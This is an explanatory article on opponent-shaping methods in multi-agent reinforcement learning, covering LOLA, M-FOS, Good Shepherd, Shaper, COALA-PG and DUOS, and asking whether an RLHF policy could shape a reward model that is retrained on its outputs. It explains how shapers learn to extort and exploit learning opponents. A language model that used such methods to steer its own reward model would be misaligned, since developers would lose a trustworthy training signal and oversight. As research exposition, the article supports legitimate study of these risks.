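# Meta-learned and model-free opponent shaping over long training horizons, and what it implies for reward models

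## What is opponent shaping, and how does a reward model keep learning?

Opponent shaping is a family of methods in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent using these methods, called the shaper, chooses its behaviour to influence how another agent learns. The learning agent is called the opponent, even when the two have interests in common. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea. Researchers have since used it to steer self-interested learners towards outcomes that are good for both agents, and also to exploit those learners. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes both uses.

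Reward models come from a different area of machine learning, the training of language models. A reward model is a learned model that scores another model's outputs, and those scores are used as the reward in training that model. Developers often retrain the reward model during this process, partly on outputs of the model it scores. The reward model is therefore also a learner, and its training data depends on another learner's behaviour.

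### Two agents that learn from each other

A policy gives the probability that an agent takes each available action in each situation. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy's parameters, a list of numbers $\theta$, to increase the agent's return, which is the sum of its rewards with later ones discounted slightly. With two learners, each agent's return depends on both policies, so the expected returns of agents 1 and 2 are functions $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$ and $V^2(\theta^1, \theta^2)$. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. General-sum games don't have this restriction, so the players' interests can partly agree and partly conflict.

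The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below come from *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), with the row player's payoff first. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* describes them as years in prison.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
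|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Yet if both defect, each gets −2, while if both cooperate, each gets −1. In the iterated version, the same two players play repeatedly, and each can base its move on what happened in earlier rounds. Most work on shaping uses policies that remember only the last round. Such a policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

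A naive learner is an agent that updates as if everyone else's behaviour were fixed. After each play of the game it takes a step along the gradient of its own return:

$$\theta^1_{k+1} = \theta^1_k + \alpha \, \nabla_{\theta^1} V^1(\theta^1_k, \theta^2_k)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\nabla_{\theta^1}$ is the direction in agent 1's parameters that raises its return fastest. The update holds the opponent's parameters $\theta^2_k$ constant, although the opponent is about to update them too.

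Two such learners usually end in mutual defection, and a calculation by Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, makes the reason plain. Take policies that respond only to the other player's last move. Let $p$ be the probability of cooperating after the other has cooperated, $q$ the probability after the other has defected, and $r = p - q$ the degree of reciprocity. If agent 1 cooperates in a fraction $x_1$ of rounds over the long run, agent 2 cooperates in a fraction $x_2 = q_2 + r_2 x_1$. With the payoffs above, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 2, so agent 1's average payoff is

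$$2x_2 - x_1 - 2 = 2q_2 - 2 + (2r_2 - 1)\,x_1 .$$

More cooperation therefore increases a learner's return only if the opponent's reciprocity $r_2$ is above one half. (With the discount factor of 0.96 common in these experiments, the threshold is about 0.52.) If $p$ and $q$ are drawn uniformly at random, $r$ averages zero and exceeds one half with probability 1/8. So from most starting points, both gradients point towards less cooperation, and both learners learn to cooperate less. Neither gradient accounts for the fact that a more reciprocal policy would have taught the other learner to cooperate.

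Naive learning in this game usually ends in mutual defection, but not always, because lowering $q$ raises $r$. If both learners stop forgiving defection while $p$ is still high, the gradients change sign and cooperation recovers. This is rare with two players. Foerster and colleagues ran pairs of naive learners 50 times and found an average payoff of −1.98 per round, almost exactly that of mutual defection. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games (2021)*, two selfish learners with random starting strategies ended in defection about 94% of the time and in cooperation about 6%. Larger groups can do better. In Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations of 2,500 naive learners, everyone came to defect if all learned at the same speed, but a population with varied learning rates settled on a forgiving form of reciprocity, because the slow learners still had a high $p$ when forgiveness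 had collapsed.

Two strategies recur in the literature on shaping, tit-for-tat and extortion. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Its reciprocity is 1, well above the threshold, so a naive learner playing against it has a gradient towards cooperation. Extortion is a related but less generous strategy that Press and Dyson (2012) introduced in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. It is a fixed policy that holds the extortioner's surplus over the mutual-defection payoff at a chosen multiple of the opponent's surplus, whatever the opponent does.

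If the multiple is three, an opponent that always cooperates averages about −1.57 with the payoffs above, and the extortioner averages about −0.71. Because −1.57 is still better than the −2 from mutual defection, an opponent that only climbs its own gradient ends up cooperating fully. Press and Dyson found this in every numerical run they tried, but did not prove it in general. Extortion does badly against a wider range of opponents. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament of 204 strategies. Three extortionate strategies outscored their opponent in about 85% of matches but finished 200th to 202nd on total score, while tit-for-tat came 69th. Extortion works only against an opponent that adapts and does not retaliate, such as a naive learner.

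### Looking one step ahead

The method of Foerster and colleagues, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness or LOLA, puts the opponent's next update into the shaper's objective. A LOLA agent maximises its return as it will be after the opponent has taken one naive step:

$$\max_{\theta^1} \; V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2), \qquad \Delta\theta^2 = \eta \, \nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1, \theta^2)$$

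The step $\Delta\theta^2$ is a gradient in the opponent's own parameters, since the opponent improves its return by changing its own policy. (Lu and colleagues misprint it, in their statement of LOLA, as a gradient in the shaper's parameters.) The step depends on $\theta^1$, because what the opponent learns depends on what it plays against, and LOLA differentiates through that dependence. For small steps this adds a correction to the naive gradient:

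$$\eta \left(\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2$$

The factor $\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1$ shows which changes in the opponent would benefit the shaper. The matrix of second derivatives shows how a change in the shaper's policy would alter the opponent's learning step. Their product moves the shaper's policy toward one where the opponent's self-interested step benefits the shaper most. The full derivative has one more term, because $\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1$ also depends on $\theta^1$. Foerster and colleagues dropped this term, and *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games (2018)* restores it to make learning stable.

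In the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA's correction favors reciprocity because an agent facing a reciprocating policy can increase its reward by learning to cooperate. Two LOLA agents with exact gradients averaged a reward of −1.06 per round, close to that of full cooperation, and learned tit-for-tat in most runs.

One of three limits that have shaped the later work is the short horizon. LOLA accounts for the effect of a single opponent update, and related methods account for a few, so a policy whose benefits appear only after fifty updates gets no credit for them.

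Another is access to the opponent's learning rule. The correction contains the opponent's parameters, return function and step size, and it assumes the opponent is a naive learner. *COLA (2022)* points out that the assumed step size may be wrong, and that the naive-learner assumption is false whenever the opponent is also a LOLA agent. An agent can estimate the opponent's parameters from observed behaviour, but when Foerster and colleagues tried this in the Coin Game, a grid-world dilemma in which cooperation means picking up only coins of one's own colour, the share of own-colour coins fell from about 80% to about 60%.

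The second derivatives are the remaining limitation. When agents have to estimate them from sampled play, the estimates are noisy, which Lu and colleagues say makes learning unstable.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents (2025)* divides the field into methods that build the opponent's update into the shaper's own learning rule, as LOLA does, and methods that learn to shape by observing how opponents change. The best-known method of the second kind is Lu and colleagues' Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), which learns by trial and error across many of the opponent's updates without differentiating through them.

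### A reward model and the loop that retrains it

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy is a language model. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the situation as the prompt plus the text written so far, the action as the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the reward as a score for the output. The score is hard to define. In one of the paper's examples, nobody can write down a formula for a funny answer, but people can say which of two answers is funnier. RLHF collects such judgements and fits a reward model to them.

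The labeller is the person or language model that makes the judgements. For a prompt $x$ and two outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$, it picks the better one. The reward model $r_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$, is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns its last internal state into a single number, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2025)* describes. A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model links these numbers to the labeller's choices:

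$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_1) - r_\phi(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean a probability of 50% for either output. A lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Only differences count, so adding the same amount to every score for a prompt changes nothing. Training maximises the probability of the choices that the labeller actually made. For a pair in which the labeller preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, let $d = r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)$. One gradient step is then

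$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + \alpha \, \big(1 - \sigma(d)\big)\, \nabla_\phi d .$$

Training on a pair that the reward model already ranks correctly by a wide margin barely changes the model, because $1 - \sigma(d)$ is close to zero, while training on a pair it ranks incorrectly changes it much more. How a reward model changes therefore depends on which pairs it is trained on as well as on their labels.

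The policy then trains on the scores. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO) (2025)* gives the usual objective:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over outputs has moved from that of a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model before this stage of training. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only near the outputs it has learned from, and a policy that moves far enough from them can find poor outputs that score highly.

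Optimisation moves a policy away from the outputs its reward model was trained on, so a reward model fitted once goes out of date. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2022)*, from the AI company Anthropic, proposed iterated online RLHF, which means collecting fresh comparisons of the latest policies' outputs and retraining. The new data included many more high-quality outputs, of which the reward model had previously seen too few. *RLHF Workflow (2024)* cites Claude and Llama 2 as projects in which this kind of training significantly improved the models.

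Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set out the loop in full. Each round runs as follows:

1. The current policy writes two outputs for each prompt.
2. The labeller marks the better one.
3. The new comparisons join, or replace, those of earlier rounds.
4. A reward model trains on the resulting data.
5. The policy trains against that reward model, and the next round begins.

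Their experiment had four rounds with 1,000 prompts each. The labeller was itself a language model, with 7 billion parameters, which stood in for people; the policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models 70 or 160 million. The labeller stayed the same throughout. The reward model changed, and the route by which earlier rounds could affect it depended on choices in the set-up. Wolf and colleagues started each reward model from the same checkpoint, so its weights carried nothing over from the last one. The past survived in the data. If all comparisons stay in the pool, outputs of the first policy still help to determine the fourth reward model; if only the latest ones stay, their influence has to pass through the policies that came after. (Iteration reduced the exploitation of the reward model in these experiments and did not end it.)

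Newer systems tie the reward model's updates more closely to the policy's training. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback (2026)* trains a policy to write critiques and, at every training iteration, updates the model that scores them before updating the policy. *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning (2026)* trains the reward model on a filtered selection of the policy's attempts. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric (2026)* alternates between training the policy and training the generator of its rubric, the list of criteria for scoring. It switches to the generator when the policy's rewards have stayed saturated for a while, so the timing of the generator's updates also depends on how the policy performs.

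In the standard loop, the policy trains much like a naive learner. Its gradient treats the reward model as fixed within a round, even though the next reward model will learn from outputs generated by the updated policy. LOLA and M-FOS exploit a similar dependence between two players in a game, which raises the question of whether a policy could also shape a reward model that keeps learning.

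## How does a shaper learn across many of its opponent's updates?

A LOLA agent would have to differentiate through a hundred of its opponent's updates to look that far ahead. M-FOS avoids this by treating the opponent's learning as part of a larger game, which Lu and colleagues call the meta-game. Each move in the meta-game is the choice of a whole policy for one inner episode, which is one play of the underlying game. The shaper plays the meta-game many times, each time against an opponent that starts learning from scratch. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the shaper to earn more reward over the full course of the opponent's learning.

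### The meta-game

Let agent 1 be the shaper and agent 2 the opponent, and let $k$ count inner episodes. Like any reinforcement-learning problem, the meta-game has a state, actions, rewards and a rule for moving to the next state:

- The state is the pair of parameter lists $(\theta^1_k, \theta^2_k)$, the policies that both agents have just played.
- The action is the shaper's next inner policy, $\theta^1_{k+1}$. A separate network, the meta-policy $\pi_\omega$, chooses it.
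- The reward is the shaper's return from one inner episode, $V^1(\theta^1_k, \theta^2_k)$.
- The transition is the opponent's update, $\theta^2_{k+1} = f(\theta^1_k, \theta^2_k)$. For a naive learner $f$ is one gradient step, but the shaper needs no formula for it.

A trial is a series of inner episodes numbered from 0 to $K$. The outer loop looks for the meta-policy parameters $\omega$ that give the highest expected return summed over the trial:

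$$\max_\omega \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{K} V^1(\theta^1_k, \theta^2_k)\right], \qquad \theta^1_{k+1} \sim \pi_\omega(\cdot \mid \theta^1_k, \theta^2_k), \qquad \theta^2_{k+1} = f(\theta^1_k, \theta^2_k)$$

Accepting less reward in an early episode is worthwhile for the shaper if it changes the opponent in a way that brings the shaper more reward in later episodes. In the prisoner's dilemma, Lu and colleagues used trials of 100 inner episodes. When they trained the meta-policy by reinforcement learning, they discounted each successive episode by a factor of 0.99, so the last one counted about 0.37 times as much as the first.

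The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Initialise $\omega$. This happens only once.
2. Begin a trial by drawing new random inner policies for both agents.
3. Reset the game and play one inner episode.
4. Let the opponent update by its own learning rule.
5. Let the meta-policy choose the shaper's next inner policy.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the trial ends.
7. Update $\omega$ to raise the return of the whole trial, and go back to step 2.

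Shaping depends on which parameters are kept at each reset. The game restarts after every inner episode, but the opponent's parameters carry over, so the shaper can build on what it has already taught the opponent. At the end of the trial, the opponent's parameters are discarded but $\omega$ is kept. Over many trials, the shaper therefore learns how such opponents learn, while each new opponent starts with no experience of the shaper. In the matrix games, each update of $\omega$ used a batch of 4,096 trials.

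Step 2 also gives the shaper a random first policy, so the shaper can't control the opponent's first update. This mattered in the Chicken Game, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses a little. After one update against most random policies, a LOLA opponent drives straight ahead with high probability. M-FOS lost to this opponent until Lu and colleagues let the shaper learn its first policy too.

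In the matrix games, the meta-policy takes in each agent's five cooperation probabilities and outputs five new ones. Neural-network policies have far too many parameters for this, so in the Coin Game, the grid-world dilemma, the meta-policy processes the play of the last episode and outputs a short vector, which the inner policy receives as an extra input. Both policies are recurrent networks, which carry memory from one input to the next. The shaper never observes the opponent's parameters in this setup, so it has to infer the opponent's policy from its behaviour.

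### Learning without a derivative through the opponent

The alternative is to differentiate the trial's return through every update. If the opponent is a naive learner with step size $\alpha$, a small change in its parameters at the start of the trial changes its parameters after $K$ updates by the factor

$$\frac{\partial \theta^2_K}{\partial \theta^2_0} = \prod_{k=0}^{K-1} \left(I + \alpha H_k\right)$$

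where $I$ is the identity matrix, $H_k$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the opponent's return at update $k$, and the shaper's policies stay fixed. A product of many similar factors rarely stays near one. If each update stretches a change by 10%, a hundred updates stretch it nearly 14,000 times. If each shrinks it by 10%, less than 0.003% of it is left. Lee and colleagues give this amplification as their reason for not differentiating through learning, and add that with two learners the chain also runs through the opponent's updates.

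When play is sampled, $H_k$ must be estimated, which also adds noise to each factor. Lu and colleagues report that Meta-MAPG, an earlier method that differentiates through both agents' updates, reached only seven updates in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. They could extend a similar method to 100 updates only by computing returns and gradients exactly, which is rarely possible outside small matrix games.

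M-FOS uses a different identity. The probability of a particular trial is a product of two sorts of factor: the meta-policy's probabilities for the inner policies it chose, and the probabilities of the opponent's updates given the policies on both sides. Only the meta-policy's probabilities contain $\omega$. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and differentiating by $\omega$ removes every term that describes the opponent:

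$$\nabla_\omega J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k} \nabla_\omega \log \pi_\omega(\theta^1_{k+1} \mid \theta^1_k, \theta^2_k) \sum_{j > k} V^1(\theta^1_j, \theta^2_j)\right]$$

Here $J$ is the expected return of a trial. The formula makes a choice more likely if the episodes after it had high returns. The opponent's learning rule affects those returns, but the shaper doesn't need to know the rule, and the rule doesn't have to be differentiable. The drawback is another kind of noise, because each choice gets credit for everything that followed it, including the effects of dozens of later choices. A usable estimate therefore takes many trials.

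The outer loop can use any optimiser that needs only the returns of trials. Lu and colleagues tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and a genetic algorithm. PPO follows a policy gradient like the one above and limits how far each update can move the policy. The genetic algorithm created 2,048 randomly altered versions of the meta-policy, kept the best one and altered it again. PPO earned more against naive learners. Against LOLA, PPO earned little more than mutual cooperation would, while the genetic algorithm found a way to exploit LOLA. The paper's main results report whichever optimiser did better in each pairing.

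Evolution strategies are a compromise between these two methods. They add random noise to the parameters at the start of a trial, leave them alone until it ends, and then move them towards the perturbations that earned more:

$$\nabla_\omega J \approx \frac{1}{N\sigma} \sum_{p=1}^{N} \epsilon_p \, \bar{R}_p, \qquad \epsilon_p \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

$\bar{R}_p$ is the return of a whole trial played with parameters $\omega + \sigma\epsilon_p$. Evolution strategies suit long trials because each trial has only one perturbation to credit, however many decisions the shaper makes. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) trained the same M-FOS design with evolution strategies and with PPO. In one of their games, a grid-world prisoner's dilemma, players collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins before they meet, and the mix they hold sets their probability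 of cooperating. M-FOS earned 15.5 per episode with evolution strategies and 7.4 with PPO, while two naive learners earned 5.6 each. Khan and colleagues concluded that only evolutionary methods work over such long horizons.

### Committing to one policy

The simplest shaper never changes its policy during a trial. Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *The Good Shepherd*, published this method at about the same time as M-FOS. It searches for the single policy $\theta^1$ that earns most in total while the opponent learns against it:

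$$\max_{\theta^1} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k} V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2_k)\right]$$

Balaguer and colleagues trained a shaper that uses one fixed policy, with no meta-policy, while its opponent learns. The policy can still respond to the opponent's moves, as tit-for-tat and extortion do, and the shaper needs no access to the opponent's parameters while it plays. They trained the policy both by differentiating through the opponent's whole learning trajectory and by evolution strategies with 256 perturbed copies. The outer loop ran 10,000 times, with 50 opponent updates in each trial. Both versions did at least as well as the best comparison strategy in each of twelve matrix games, and did better in the prisoner's dilemma. Differentiating through 50 updates was feasible because the games are tiny and their returns can be computed exactly.

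Balaguer and colleagues also tested a trained shaper on people. Four players each put part of an endowment into a common pool, the pool grew by a factor of 1.6, and the shaper divided the proceeds, aiming to raise the players' average welfare. It had trained only on simulated gradient learners, yet over ten rounds with human groups it produced higher welfare than the standard division rules they compared it with. They collected data from 236 groups but discarded 39% of the responses, which were random moves substituted for players who had dropped out.

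An opponent can learn the best response to a fixed policy. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, so a learner can exploit any regularity in a fixed policy. The safest fixed policy is to play at random, which earns zero on average. Khan and colleagues found that the Good Shepherd method earned zero on average, while shapers with a memory won most rounds. To keep exploiting a learner in this game, the shaper has to change its policy as the learner adapts.

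### One network with two kinds of memory

Khan and colleagues distinguish two things a shaper may need to remember. History is what has happened so far in the current inner episode. Tit-for-tat requires it, because a player must remember a defection to respond to it. Context is what happened in earlier episodes of the trial, and it contains the evidence of how the opponent is learning. The Good Shepherd method has at most one round of history and no context. M-FOS has both, but it splits them between two networks, and its meta-policy receives only the latest episode's play.

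Shaper uses a single recurrent network that picks actions directly. Its memory carries over from one inner episode to the next and resets only when the trial ends. The network's weights stay fixed during the trial, so any change in its behaviour must come from this memory. Evolution strategies then update the weights. Because Shaper doesn't choose a separate inner policy, the outer loop has a simpler search. In the grid-world prisoner's dilemma, Shaper earned 22.4 per episode, about 45% more than M-FOS trained with the same optimiser.

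Khan and colleagues tested each kind of memory separately. To test context, they had the opponent in the prisoner's dilemma stop learning after two episodes. An opponent that has stopped learning can't be shaped, so the best reply is to exploit its fixed policy. Shaper switched to defection and earned −0.8 per round, while a version without context did not change its play and earned −1.25. In matching pennies with episodes of only two rounds, wiping the memory between episodes removed the whole advantage. With episodes of 100 rounds it made no difference, since the shaper could work out the opponent's current policy from a single episode. Context therefore matters most when episodes are short or when the opponent's way of learning changes.

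Khan and colleagues also examined a problem that M-FOS had handled in its code but not discussed. Opponents usually play a minibatch of episodes in parallel and average over them before updating. If a shaper keeps a separate memory for each parallel game, each memory covers only a fraction of what the opponent learns from. Khan and colleagues therefore blended each memory with the average of all the memories at every step. This sped up M-FOS in the prisoner's dilemma and made no significant difference elsewhere, perhaps because the parallel games were too similar for the average to add much information.

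### Opponents that learn from minibatches

Minibatches also affect the shaper's gradient. Suppose an opponent averages over $B$ parallel games before each update. One action by the shaper then affects the return of its own game directly, but changes the opponent's update by only about $1/B$ of what it would if there were a single game. On the other hand, that small change alters the opponent's behaviour in all $B$ games from then on. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients*, derived a gradient that weighs these effects correctly, and called it COALA-PG. For a shaper with parameters $\omega$ playing $K$ inner episodes of $T$ steps each, it is

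$$\nabla_\omega J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{b=1}^{B} \sum_{t=1}^{KT} \nabla_\omega \log \pi_\omega(a^b_t \mid h^b_t) \left(\frac{1}{B} \sum_{u=t}^{e(t)} r^b_u + \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b'=1}^{B} \sum_{u=e(t)+1}^{KT} r^{b'}_u\right)\right]$$

In game $b$ at step $t$, $a^b_t$ is the shaper's action, $h^b_t$ is everything it has observed in that game since the trial began, and $r^b_t$ is its reward. The last step of the current inner episode is $e(t)$. Inside the large brackets, the first sum covers the rest of the current episode in the same game. The double sum averages everything that comes after the opponent's next update over all the games.

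The proof applies the policy-gradient identity to the average return of the $B$ games. At first this credits each action with the later rewards of every game. But until the opponent updates, an action in one game can't affect the rewards in another, so the terms that pair them average to zero and drop out. The remaining terms give an unbiased estimate, meaning that its average over many samples is the true gradient.

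M-FOS leaves out the factor $1/B$ in front of the current episode, so its gradient gives that episode $B$ times too much weight compared with the future. (One sentence in the paper's results says the reverse, but its equations agree with this.) Meulemans and colleagues used $B = 16$ in the prisoner's dilemma. Defection always earns more reward within the current episode, and when that episode gets 16 times too much weight, this gain exceeds the benefit of teaching the opponent to cooperate. A shaper trained with the M-FOS gradient defected from the start of the trial. The COALA-PG shaper first shaped the naive learner into cooperating and then exploited it towards the end. A plain policy gradient that treated every parallel game separately failed in the same way as M-FOS.

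The M-FOS paper does not explain how it handles minibatches, so Meulemans and colleagues reconstructed its gradient from the published code and applied it to their own network. The factor missing from that gradient does not affect Lu and colleagues' results for the prisoner's dilemma, which used exact returns instead of sampled games, but it may help explain why M-FOS did so badly with PPO in Khan and colleagues' comparison. With the corrected gradient, Meulemans and colleagues used PPO to train shapers over trials of 100 episodes with 64 steps each, in a game where players must clean a river before they can harvest apples. This shows that policy gradients can work over long horizons, but they didn't run evolution strategies on the same game, so which optimiser is better there remains open.

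Like most machine learning models, a reward model trains on batches of data, so a single output of the policy affects it only slightly. An estimator that underweights this effect will miss opportunities to shape the reward model.

### Learning an update rule

M-FOS, Shaper and COALA-PG store what the shaper learns about teaching its opponent in a trained network, and that knowledge is hard to extract and apply to another policy. In matrix games, M-FOS also has to observe the opponent's policy. Lee and colleagues addressed both problems with DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping), in which the outer loop trains an update rule. A separate, much simpler network plays the game. It starts each trial with a random policy, and the rule changes that policy after each inner episode.

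After each inner episode of 20 rounds, the rule receives a record for each of the five situations that a policy with one round of memory can face. The record contains how often the situation arose, how often the opponent then took each action, the agent's probability of each action and the agent's average reward. The rule also receives the agent's payoff table and has a recurrent memory of earlier episodes. It outputs a number between −1 and 1 for each situation and adds it to the log-odds that the agent cooperates there. A change of 1 would raise a 50% chance of cooperating to 73%. At deployment, the rule receives the opponent's moves, which any player can observe, but never the opponent's policy, parameters, payoffs or learning rule.

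The training objective is a weighted sum of exact returns over a trial of 100 updates:

$$J(\omega) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{100} w_k V_k\right], \qquad w_k = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{h \ge k} \frac{1}{h+1}, \qquad h \in \{10, 25, 50, 100\}$$

$V_k$ is the agent's return after $k$ updates. The weights average four horizons, so the initial policy counts sixteen times as much as the final one. A rule that shapes its opponent quickly therefore scores higher than one that takes longer.

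To estimate the gradient, Lee and colleagues add random noise to the rule's output during training. If the rule outputs the changes $y_k$ after episode $k$, the agent applies $\tilde{y}_k$, drawn from a normal distribution around $y_k$ with standard deviation 0.3. Each episode then contributes

$$\hat{g}_k = (G_k - b_k)\, \nabla_\omega \log \mathcal{N}(\tilde{y}_k;\, y_k, \sigma^2 I), \qquad G_k = \sum_{j > k} w_j V_j$$

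The agent plays four trials from the same starting policies against the same opponent. For each trial, the baseline $b_k$ is the average of $G_k$ in the other three. If the noise made the agent more forgiving after episode $k$ and the return from the rest of the trial was higher than $b_k$, the gradient moves the rule towards forgiveness. Like M-FOS, the estimator needs no derivative through the game or the opponent's learning. It is also less noisy than a gradient over single actions, because the agent makes one noisy decision per episode instead of twenty. Exact returns also reduce noise, but they limit this version to small games.

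DUOS trains against a mix of naive learners, copies of itself and two simple opponents, one that almost always cooperates and one that almost always defects. In six further training rounds, Lee and colleagues trained new opponents to exploit the current rule and added them to the mix. The finished rule relies on changing its policy as the opponent learns. In the prisoner's dilemma, naive learners came to cooperate with it in 92.9% of rounds, but in only 14.1% when Lee and colleagues replayed the trials with DUOS's final policy fixed from the start.

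The Coin Game has too many situations for the rule to make a separate change for each, so it could only scale the steps of a standard policy-gradient learner. The scaling factor was between −1 and 1 and depended on which coins the players had last collected. The learned factors were all close to 1, which amounts to ordinary learning without shaping. Lee and colleagues suspect that this form of rule is too restrictive.

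### Shapers that play each other

LOLA assumes that its opponent is a naive learner. An agent that instead differentiated through its opponent's LOLA update would have to correct the next level as well, and so on without end. Model-free shapers avoid this regress because each treats the other as part of the meta-game and learns from the returns, whatever the other is doing.

The original problem returns one level up, though, because each outer loop now improves its own meta-policy as if the other's were fixed, just as a naive learner does with its policy. Lu and colleagues note that the result depends heavily on the starting point and can be unstable. To address this, they have each shaper play a naive learner with probability $\lambda$ and another shaper otherwise. They start with only naive learners ($\lambda = 1$) and lower $\lambda$ to zero slowly enough that the shapers stay close to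 their best play throughout. Shapers trained this way mostly arrived at tit-for-tat and cooperated.

Meulemans and colleagues later explained why this order works. Against naive learners, a shaper learns extortion. In the version that takes three times the opponent's surplus, an extortioner can cooperate with probability 5/7 after the other player cooperates and never after it defects. This reciprocity of 5/7 is high enough that the other player earns more by cooperating. When two extortioners meet, neither can shape the other's policy within a trial, but each can earn more by cooperating, so both learn to cooperate more and cooperation replaces extortion.

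Shapers that never meet a naive learner lack this starting point. In Meulemans and colleagues' experiments, groups made up only of shapers ended in mutual defection, because no opponent changed within a trial and so shapers could not discover that reciprocity teaches cooperation. When naive learners permanently made up three quarters of the opponents, with no annealing, the COALA-PG shapers extorted them and cooperated with each other, although shapers were not told which kind of opponent they faced. Even shapers that started out defecting escaped mutual defection, since an agent that always defects can earn more from naive learners by sometimes rewarding their cooperation.

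A longer horizon alone doesn't produce cooperation. Two LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few updates ahead, but when they looked 20 updates ahead, both tried to extort each other and both did badly. Over that many updates, the opponent each agent simulated had drifted too far from the real one. Cooperation returned when Meulemans and colleagues added the ordinary gradient against the opponent's current policy.

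Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Leading the Pack*, evolved several Shaper agents together as a group in games of three to five players. Each candidate group played against copies of the same naive learners, and the most successful groups supplied the next generation. Members of different groups never played each other. This makes it easier for shapers to adapt to one another, but they may depend on partners they have trained with. In the prisoner's dilemma, total welfare peaked when about a third of the players were shapers and fell when shapers became the majority.

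Attempts to reproduce cooperation between shapers have had mixed results. Lee and colleagues retrained M-FOS with the annealing schedule and got almost full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the Coin Game only one of three runs with the original code passed their check. They also rebuilt COALA-PG, which has no public code. Their version learned to exploit naive learners but did not reproduce the cooperation that Meulemans and colleagues found in mixed groups. DUOS cooperates reliably with its own copies, at least in the prisoner's dilemma, but its training makes this easier. When two copies meet in training, both receive the average of their two returns, so neither can gain at the other's expense.

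## How well do shapers do against opponents that learn?

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS averaged −0.51 per round over a trial against a naive learner, and the learner averaged −2.14. When Lu and colleagues played LOLA against the same kind of learner, LOLA averaged −1.30 and the learner −1.52. Two players who always cooperate earn −1 each per round, so LOLA did a little worse than full cooperation, while M-FOS did much better at the learner's expense. The players' scores for a round differ by 3 points when only one of them defects and are equal otherwise. M-FOS's average lead of 1.63 therefore means that it defected on a cooperating learner in at least 54% of rounds.

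### How M-FOS exploits a naive learner

M-FOS starts the trial with tit-for-tat, which gives the learner a gradient towards cooperation. Once the learner cooperates often enough, the shaper alternates between two policies. One resembles extortion and cooperates just enough that the learner still earns more by cooperating. The other defects, which earns the shaper 0 and the learner −3 while the learner is still cooperating. Defection also teaches the learner to defect, so the shaper switches back to the first policy before the learner has stopped cooperating. The learner's policy oscillates for the rest of the trial.

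This alternation explains how the learner can end up below −2, the payoff for mutual defection. Any player can guarantee itself at least −2 by always defecting, so extortion can't hold a well-adapted opponent below that. The harshest extortion leaves a cooperating opponent with barely more than −2 and gives the extortioner about −0.5. M-FOS averaged almost as much over the whole trial, including the early episodes when it was still rewarding cooperation. It could do so because a naive learner takes only one gradient step per episode and needs several to respond when the shaper starts to defect. By then, the shaper has switched back.

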